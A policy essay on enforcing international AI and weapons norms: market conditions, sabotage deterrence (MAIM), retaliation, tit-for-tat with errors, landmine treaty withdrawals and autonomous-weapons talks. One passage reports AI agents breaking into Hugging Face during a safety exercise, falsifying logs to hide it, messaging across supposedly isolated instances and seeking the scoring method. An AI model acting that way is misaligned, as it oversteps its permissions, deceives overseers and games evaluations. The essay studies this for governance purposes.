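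Aviation shows that great powers can accept conditions of this kind. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet international safety standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. These rules are easier to enforce because aircraft have to land where officials can see them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Goods made with AI are also hard to police, since officials can't tell by looking at a shirt whether it was designed with a forbidden model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and dropped it after experts found it impracticable. A ban on buying AI services would be easier to enforce than one on everything made with them.

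Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr (2026) propose starting without the great powers. As PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. Companies would have to accept independent audits and have their models tested before release. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and try to agree on a common agenda before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

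| | Certifying countries | Conditions on middle powers' markets |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the condition | Governments and their regulators | AI companies |
| What members withhold | Their markets, and possibly chips | Their markets |
| Who has to join | Enough large markets to make exclusion hurt | Enough middle powers to matter to AI companies |
| Effect on a training run | Direct, if the standards cover training | Mostly indirect, because the tests come before release |

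Market access is valuable enough to secure modest conditions. Suppose a company earns 100, including 30 from the middle powers, and testing would cost it 5. It would keep 95 by agreeing to test and 70 by leaving their markets, so it would agree. If the middle powers instead demanded that it abandon a training run worth 40, it would keep only 60 by agreeing and would do better to leave. The plan could therefore make tests and audits normal, but it would struggle to stop a run that a company considered essential. Testing before release also comes after training, which is too late if the danger begins inside the developer's own data centre.

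Neither plan covers military AI. Trager and colleagues leave it out because they expect progress there to be slower. Laws on civilian AI often exclude defence, as the European Union's AI Act does, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). So neither plan would restrain an army that wanted autonomous weapons, and a government could evade both by having its military carry out a forbidden training run.

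Middle powers also depend on the companies they would be trying to discipline. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Washington might cut off a coalition's supply before the coalition closed its market. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that advocates of AI safety should pay more attention to these countries' national interests and less to global governance.

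Some middle powers could threaten to cut off supplies as well as access to their markets. The Netherlands supplies chipmaking machines, Germany mirrors and South Korea memory chips, and every leading American developer needs all three, directly or through its suppliers. Losing them would disrupt training itself, and a developer can do without Dutch customers more easily than without chips made with Dutch machines. But these countries rely on the United States for their defence, and cutting off supplies would lose their companies their largest customers. They are more likely to use the threat to keep their own access to AI than to enforce a limit on American training runs.

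## Retaliating in kind and threatening sabotage

A government that has no chips or markets to withhold can still threaten to stop following the norm. Retaliation in kind means answering a breach with the same conduct, such as fielding a forbidden weapon after a rival does. It requires no vote or coalition. The threat is also easier to believe than a threat of sanctions, because the retaliating government often gains something from the conduct it had given up.

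The threat works best between two parties that value the rule about equally, when retaliation hurts the violator and hardly anybody else. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It refused inspections and stopped sharing most data. The United States then withheld much of its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, so Russia lost information about American forces. This removed Russia's advantage, but Russia did not resume inspections. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

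Retaliation in kind often hurts people who had no part in the breach. In October 1942 Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners after finding British orders to tie captives' hands. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. They stopped after two months, but Germany continued for about a year. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners and against civilians in enemy hands, and a 1977 protocol extends the ban to civilians generally, though not every state accepts it. If an enemy sent autonomous drones to kill civilians, an army bound by that protocol couldn't lawfully do the same. It could use such drones against soldiers, provided that only a political promise had kept it from doing so before.

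Answering one dangerous training run with another adds to the danger for everyone, including the retaliating government's own people. If each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent. The threat of retaliation might still deter a rival that hopes to get ahead, since a competing run would reduce its chance of doing so.

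### Gas in the Second World War

Poison gas is the usual example of a weapon that states held back from using for fear of retaliation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but many states reserved the right to reply in kind, and the protocol set no other penalty. Britain and Germany had stocks of gas in the Second World War but never used them in battle against each other. Moral scruples can't explain Hitler's restraint, because his regime murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps.

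The pattern of use elsewhere supports the retaliation theory. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935-36 and Japan used gas in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Japan hardly used gas against American forces. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, Britain would gas German cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an industrial chemist, Otto Ambros, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. This mistaken belief may have strengthened the deterrent.

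Keeping gas weapons on hand to deter an attack was itself dangerous. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, Italy, that was carrying mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of people.

Fear of retaliation explains less about restraint near the end of the war. By 1945 Japan could have done little to retaliate if the United States had gassed its island garrisons, but the Americans held back. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 never to use gas first. Britain was less committed to restraint, and in 1940 it had planned to gas German troops if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing Germany. They advised against it, partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

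In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Leaders feared retaliation in all three cases, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about how to win. Britain's air force had organised itself around bombing the enemy's homeland, and Germany's submarine commanders expected to attack shipping. No leading service in either country had built its plans around gas, which slows an advance because soldiers have to wear masks and decontaminate the ground.

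Legro's theory explains why the same two enemies kept one rule and broke the others, but it doesn't explain why Japan's army used gas on the Chinese and not on the Americans. Armies probably had so little interest in gas that the prospect of retaliation was enough to deter them. That is discouraging for limits on autonomous drones, because armies are already building their plans around drones.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

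Sabotage avoids adding a second dangerous project to the first, because it tries to stop the violator instead of copying it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep any state from dominating the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has four steps:

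1. A state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all others and even disarm their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, they would be in danger too, so rivals have reason to stop it either way.
2. The clearest trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and build their own successors.
3. Rivals watch for such a project and interfere with it, mildly at first and then more severely if it continues.
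4. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

The severity of the interference rises roughly as follows.

| Response | Purpose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learn how far the project has got | Small, since states already do it |
| Covert sabotage | Slow or spoil the work without claiming responsibility | The owner blames an ordinary fault, or the wrong country |
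| Open cyberattack | Disable the project and show resolve | The public demands a reply |
| Physical attack on data centres | Destroy the equipment | War |
| Threats against other targets | Force the state to stop | Nuclear war |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this position, whether or not they adopt a doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) explain that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them. The leading projects depend on large, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security.

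The size of these sites supports the claim that they are vulnerable. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that one Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses draws an estimated 751 megawatts and has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. These attacks show that cheap drones can reach such buildings, but they are much weaker evidence about whether China would attack one in Indiana.

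To make the situation safer, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that states discuss in advance what would provoke each response, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections. They also advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* argues that one advantage of such mutual deterrence is that it would slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up.

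### Would anyone see the trigger in time?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that there will be an obvious moment to act. He expects progress through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable line and that a threat need not have an exact one. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has brought down the American power grid.

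The power grid is a less useful comparison than it seems, because any attack on a grid is a hostile act, while companies routinely use AI in research for ordinary reasons. A company could give AI a little more of the work each month until no person was directing it, and a rival would have to decide at what point an attack was justified.

A state threatening sabotage would also have to see inside its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can't observe each other's AI development well and that sudden advances might surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. They hope fear of attack will lead governments to permit more inspection, but governments might just as easily hide their work better.

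Rivals may also have little time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires a stage of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt before it leads to AI smarter than people. He thinks recursion might finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if necessary. An earlier trigger would leave more time but cause more false alarms, because it would catch more ordinary research.

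### Would the threat deter anyone?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, noticed that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to give up its project. The state loses about as much by giving up the project as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try.

In the earlier racing example, a government's payoff is 30 for restraint and 100 for sole control of the AI, leaving aside the risk of losing control. If sabotage stops the project but does no further damage, the government's payoff returns to 30.

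| Further loss when sabotage succeeds | Chance of success needed to deter the project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 50 | 58% |

Sabotage that merely undoes the gain therefore deters a determined government only if it is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the scheme can be useful even if it doesn't deter the project, because a government that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and may choose methods that alarm its rivals less. They also say sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it. Anonymous sabotage may deter a project, but it does little to uphold a norm, because other states can't connect the damage with a breach.

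The dispute over whether a lead of a few months could become decisive also matters here. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt it could in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could make it decisive. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, governments have less reason to attack, but also less reason to break a limit in the first place.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

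Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Mazarr doubts that either could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

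Other work is similarly divided. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a permanent advantage, even if they were unsure that such an advantage was possible. *The Closing Window* (2026) says leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but argues that those worried enough to limit their own AI projects would probably also enforce the limit on others. That argument is weaker when the rival is a nuclear power, because a leader who fears both the AI and a war can choose to tolerate the AI.

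Cyberattacks are easier to threaten than bombing. Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, thinks they might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls bombing the most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

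The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat can work even when nobody would deliberately carry it out. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can make an accident more likely by behaving recklessly. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Minor sabotage could work this way, by making both governments fear where it might lead. The danger is real only because they could lose control of events, so such threats are a poor way to enforce a rule for decades.

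Both sides would also have reasons to move first. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so it would want to hurry. Its rival, expecting this, would want to strike early. Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack and so had little to gain by launching one. Hendrycks and Khoja say the temptation to move first comes from superintelligence itself, and that mild early responses would give states a chance to understand each other before anything worse happened.

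Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger protection for society as a whole. His plan depends on progress being gradual. He also suggests concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make an attack harder but would also hide computing from inspectors, making a limit on training harder to verify.

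### When the only penalty is the end of the agreement

A milder threat is to stop complying and stop allowing verification. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when this would be enough to hold two rivals to limits on AI. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. *U* is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

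**U × (1 − d) × q < 1**

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning, *q*, is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, but a one in three risk of catastrophe raises it to 75 per cent. Fast detection keeps *q* close to 50 per cent, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

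Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to a catastrophe. If we count defeat as 0.5 instead of 0 and otherwise use the first set of figures, a 61 per cent chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A government that thinks it could tolerate losing is therefore harder to restrain.

They also compare two designs that use a security processor fitted to AI chips. In one, the processor only verifies what the chips have been doing, so the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers a breach. In the other, the processor blocks forbidden computations, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. The design that only verifies gives a cheater less of a lead, but it leaves every party with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so one breach could set off a very fast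 race.

Another option lies between ending the agreement and sabotage. Chips could be designed to need regular digital licences from both blocs, so either side could switch off much of the other's AI computing by withholding its licence, without attacking anything. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM. The scheme would require secure chips that don't yet exist, and each government would have to give its main rival an off switch for much of its AI computing.

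### When either threat is credible

An assessor can test both threats against the same requirements.

| Requirement | Threat to stop complying | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Others discover the breach before the violator has a large lead | Others discover it, and know where the project is, while they can still stop it |
| Ability | They can resume the forbidden conduct quickly | They can do lasting damage without nuclear weapons |
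| Willingness | They would rather race than comply alone | They fear the project more than the violator's reply |
| Deterrence | The violator values the norm more than its likely lead | Failure is nearly certain, or the violator loses more than the project |
| Reassurance | They will keep complying if the violator does | They will leave the violator alone if it stops |

Governments often neglect to reassure the countries they threaten. If China expected the United States to sabotage its AI projects whether or not it kept to a limit on training, the threat would give it no reason to keep to the limit. The American government would have to say which projects it would tolerate and then leave them alone, even those that helped China compete.

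A government can show that it is able to retaliate by keeping chips, staff and a partly trained model ready, so that it could quickly resume forbidden training. But those preparations also shorten its own breakout time, so its rival may see them as the start of a breach. The parties could reduce this suspicion by agreeing on how much each may keep in reserve and letting inspectors count it.

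## Keeping a norm from unravelling after a breach

The first question after an alleged breach is whether it was deliberate. Retaliating for an accidental breach can start a feud that destroys a norm both sides still want, while excusing a deliberate one encourages the violator to try again.

### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, breaches happen because the wording leaves room for honest disagreement, a government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. Chayes and Chayes think talks and assistance suit such cases better than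 sanctions. They also expect treaties to survive some breaches, as speed limits do even though many drivers go slightly too fast.

One of their examples is a Soviet radar. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border and facing across Siberia, and claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty, but complained for years and tied progress on later arms agreements to the radar. The Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Some observers thought the United States had encouraged the breach by not reacting to earlier radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border.

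Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states mostly comply because they choose easy treaties. They argue that deeper agreements, meaning those that make states depart further from what they would otherwise have done, need harsher punishment. In their model of a tariff treaty, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

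Downs and his colleagues also point to deliberate breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced, which neither vague treaty wording nor a lack of means to comply explains. They admit that the last big nuclear treaties of the Cold War required deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, but the Soviet Union was by then changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway.

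Each account fits a different part of the AI problem. A limit on training would require the leading countries to give up a lot, so other parties must be ready to punish a large forbidden run. They may also have to demand that the run stop before they know who ordered it or agree on why, because the model could be finished by then. Late notifications, disputes over what counts as one run and software faults call for explanation and repair before any punishment. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported in November 2026 does not yet name anything that either side must give up, so compliance with it would reveal little.

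### What mistakes do to a norm

Take the earlier weapons game, in which a government gets 5 for breaching alone, 3 if both comply, 1 if both breach and 0 if only the other breaches. Suppose each government starts by complying and then copies whatever the other did in the previous round. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, works perfectly until somebody makes a mistake:

1. One government breaches by accident and gets 5, while the other gets 0.
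2. In the next round the other retaliates. The first complies, because it is copying the other's earlier compliance.
3. The two now take turns to breach, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes, and each averages 2.5.
4. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both breaching in every round.
5. If both are breaching, they go on until one of them complies by mistake, which starts the alternation again.

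In the long run the two sides spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, so each side averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't change that average. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake in each round, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds. That is half a century if a round lasts a year, but less than two months if two armies' drones meet every day.

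More forgiving strategies do much better. The averages below assume the same 1 per cent chance of a mistake.

| Response to a breach | Long-run average | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End cooperation for good | About 1 | One accident ends the norm |
| Copy the other side's last move | 2.25 | One accident starts a feud |
| Forgive one breach in four, at random | 2.96 | A violator can pass off a deliberate breach as an accident |
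| Accept one retaliation after one's own mistake | 2.98 | Both sides must agree on who breached first |
| Never retaliate | 2.99 | Anyone can breach freely |

The payoffs limit how often one side can forgive breaches without encouraging them. Suppose a deliberate breach gains 2 in the first round. If the other side retaliates once, the violator loses 3 in the next round, which is worth 2.7 today with a discount factor of 0.9. If the other side forgives one breach in four, the expected loss is about 2.03, just enough to outweigh the gain. If it forgives one in three, the expected loss falls to 1.8, and the violator gains more than it loses. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) points out that an occasional "error" may be a deliberate attempt to gain from a breach. Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, or a violator will wait until it knows a breach will go unpunished.

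A contrite government accepts retaliation for its own mistake and doesn't hit back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. Contrition fails when one side misperceives what the other did. After a false accusation, the accuser believes its retaliation is justified and the accused sees an unprovoked breach, so neither thinks it is at fault. The dispute over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020 could have followed this pattern if the United States had responded with its own test.

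Forgiving every breach also endangers a norm, but more slowly. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how players who copy each other's moves can gradually give way to players who always cooperate, which then lets cheats take over. Norms in Axelrod's simulations failed in much the same way, because players stopped punishing violations.

### An attack that nobody ordered

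AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can break a rule without any person deciding to break it. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide their activity. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also reported that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

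According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers and might have had to wait a week for an explanation. The false logs would have made that explanation harder to believe. A government that had ordered such an attack could also claim that an agent had escaped.

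Chayes and Chayes would probably class the Hugging Face attack as a failure of capacity, since OpenAI couldn't control what it was running, though OpenAI had plenty of money and expertise and chose to run the agents. A better rule would hold owners responsible for the damage their agents cause, whatever the owners intended, and require them to stop the agents, hand over records and improve safeguards before starting again. Proof of intent would bring a heavier penalty. Owners would gain less from falsely claiming an accident, because they would have the same obligations after an accident.

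### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. An earlier attempt failed in 2024, when Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became more interested in May 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them.

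*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House text doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing the incident channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

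Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA he expected one trigger for a call to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more calls, but it would give warning before anyone was hurt. He added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it learns of them and can warn the other.

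The owner of a runaway agent also needs a reason to report it. Suppose the other side has a one in two chance of discovering the incident without a report, and would impose a penalty of 10 if the owner had hidden it. The expected penalty for hiding it is then 5, so the owner does better to report it only if the penalty for a reported incident is lower than that. The two governments could agree in advance to reduce the penalty for reported incidents, and withdraw the reduction if the report proved false.

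A crisis channel is useful only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could help if an autonomous weapon fired by mistake, provided that officers on both sides were allowed to answer calls.

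### The landmine ban under strain

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty shows what can happen when parties stop believing that they can safely follow a norm. It forbids antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, and requires members to destroy their stocks. These mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends, and the campaign against them stigmatized them even among those outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting the mines in 1992, and in 2014 it gave up using them outside the Korean peninsula. Dozens of armed groups, which can't sign treaties, have also renounced them.

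Stigma alone didn't bind later American governments. In 2020, President Trump cancelled the limits on using antipersonnel mines. President Biden restored the limits in 2022 but sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. The second Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

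Five members have left the Ottawa Convention on antipersonnel mines, the first to do so in its history. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in late 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Polish officials argued that keeping to the ban would put their country at a dangerous disadvantage, and that mines had slowed the Russian advance in 2022. Poland is seeking almost 15 million mines. But its deputy defence minister told the Associated Press that it would lay them only if Russian aggression became a realistic threat, as The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* reports.

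In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend the Mine Ban Treaty rather than withdraw from it. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that such a suspension is unlawful and that Ukraine has since produced and used new antipersonnel mines, including some that drones can deliver. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it isn't a neutral observer, but its legal reading fits a treaty meant to apply in wartime.

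Other members mostly responded with criticism. Norway, which also borders Russia, said it regretted Finland's decision and would stay in. No member is known to have imposed sanctions on the five, which had a legal right to leave and are allies of many remaining members. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that Lebanon joined during a conflict, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle. The treaty now has 162 members.

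Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. This is weak evidence that the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty caused harm, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined it, according to figures in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

The withdrawals fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues that agreements need stronger enforcement when they require states to give up more. Poland ratified the ban in 2012, when it expected no invasion and gave up little by joining. After Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in 2022, keeping the same promise meant giving up much more, but the treaty's enforcement was no stronger. A limit on training could also come to require a much larger sacrifice if a government believed that its rival was about to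 win the AI race.

### Strain or decay

*Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, distinguishes disputes over how a norm applies to a particular case from disputes over whether the norm is valid at all. Disputes over application can strengthen a norm, because states clarify what it requires while accepting that it binds them, but widespread disputes over validity tend to weaken it. *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), by Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, puts more weight on what happens after a violation, and argues that a norm decays when violators go unpunished and other states copy them.

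By the first test, Poland has done more damage to the landmine norm than Ukraine, although only Ukraine broke the treaty. Ukraine presents its suspension as a temporary response to an invasion. Poland left lawfully, much as Anthropic openly replaced its pledge to pause, but Polish officials now defend the weapon itself. But if every country at war could suspend the ban, it would have no practical effect, even if all of them still praised it. A rule on autonomous weapons with a broad wartime exception would have the same defect.

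An assessor can use the following signs to tell the two conditions apart.

| What to watch | Strain a norm can survive | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| The violator's defence | It denies the breach or claims a narrow exception | It says the conduct is right |
| Other parties | They object, even if the violator is an ally | They stay silent or claim the same exception |
| States that leave | They face one particular threat | They face no such threat |
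| Preparations | Small reserves, with stated limits on their use | Mass production and new military plans |
| Reports and inspections | The violator is late but catches up | It refuses them |
| Related norms | Their membership holds | They lose members too |

The norm against landmines is decaying along Russia's border and holding in most other regions. So far, only countries along that border have withdrawn from the ban, and new members are still joining. But Poland plans to mass-produce mines, and Lithuania left the separate ban on cluster munitions in March 2025. The clearest sign of wider decay would be the withdrawal of a country that Russia doesn't threaten.

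### Letting a violator return

A violator with no way back has little reason to stop. The other parties should therefore set the terms of return in advance, and make them strict enough that a breach still doesn't pay:

1. **Stop and disclose.** The violator ends the breach and says what it did, who ordered it and what remains.
2. **Give up the gain.** It dismantles what it built, as Moscow agreed to do with the Krasnoyarsk radar.
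3. **Repair the harm.** It pays those it injured, even if the breach was an accident.
4. **Accept closer inspection.** The extra checks last for a fixed period and end if inspectors find nothing new.
5. **Regain its rights.** The others restore trade, votes or chip supplies once it has met the earlier terms.

A violator's gain is hardest to reverse after a forbidden training run, because nobody can prove that the violator has deleted every copy of the model. Inspectors could instead limit the chips the violator has for running the model or training a successor. A violator with armed drones might have to hand over the drones themselves, because it could easily switch their software back to the forbidden version.

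Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained, but need not match the harm the breach caused. If a government gained 2 units from a breach that set its rival back 10, it could regain its rights after losing slightly more than 2, provided others were sure to catch it next time. If they were not sure to catch it, it would have to lose more.

The violator must also believe that compliance will protect it. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. NATO was responding to attacks on civilians, not to a breach of the weapons deal, but other governments could still conclude that disarming had left Gaddafi vulnerable.

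## A worked assessment: human control over weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty to restrict them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to ban or limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2021 a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing those negotiations.

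### The norm as it stands

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text contains a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability.

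The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained one of its boundaries on the experts' last day. A weapon counts as autonomous if officers name only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them, but the case is different if they send it against a particular formation they have identified themselves. So a drone ordered to attack any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon, while the same drone sent against one known column may not be. Commanders could apply that distinction, but an outsider who finds a burnt-out tank can't tell which order the drone was given.

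The experts gave up a lot to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" only restates duties a state already has.

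On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States had instead proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

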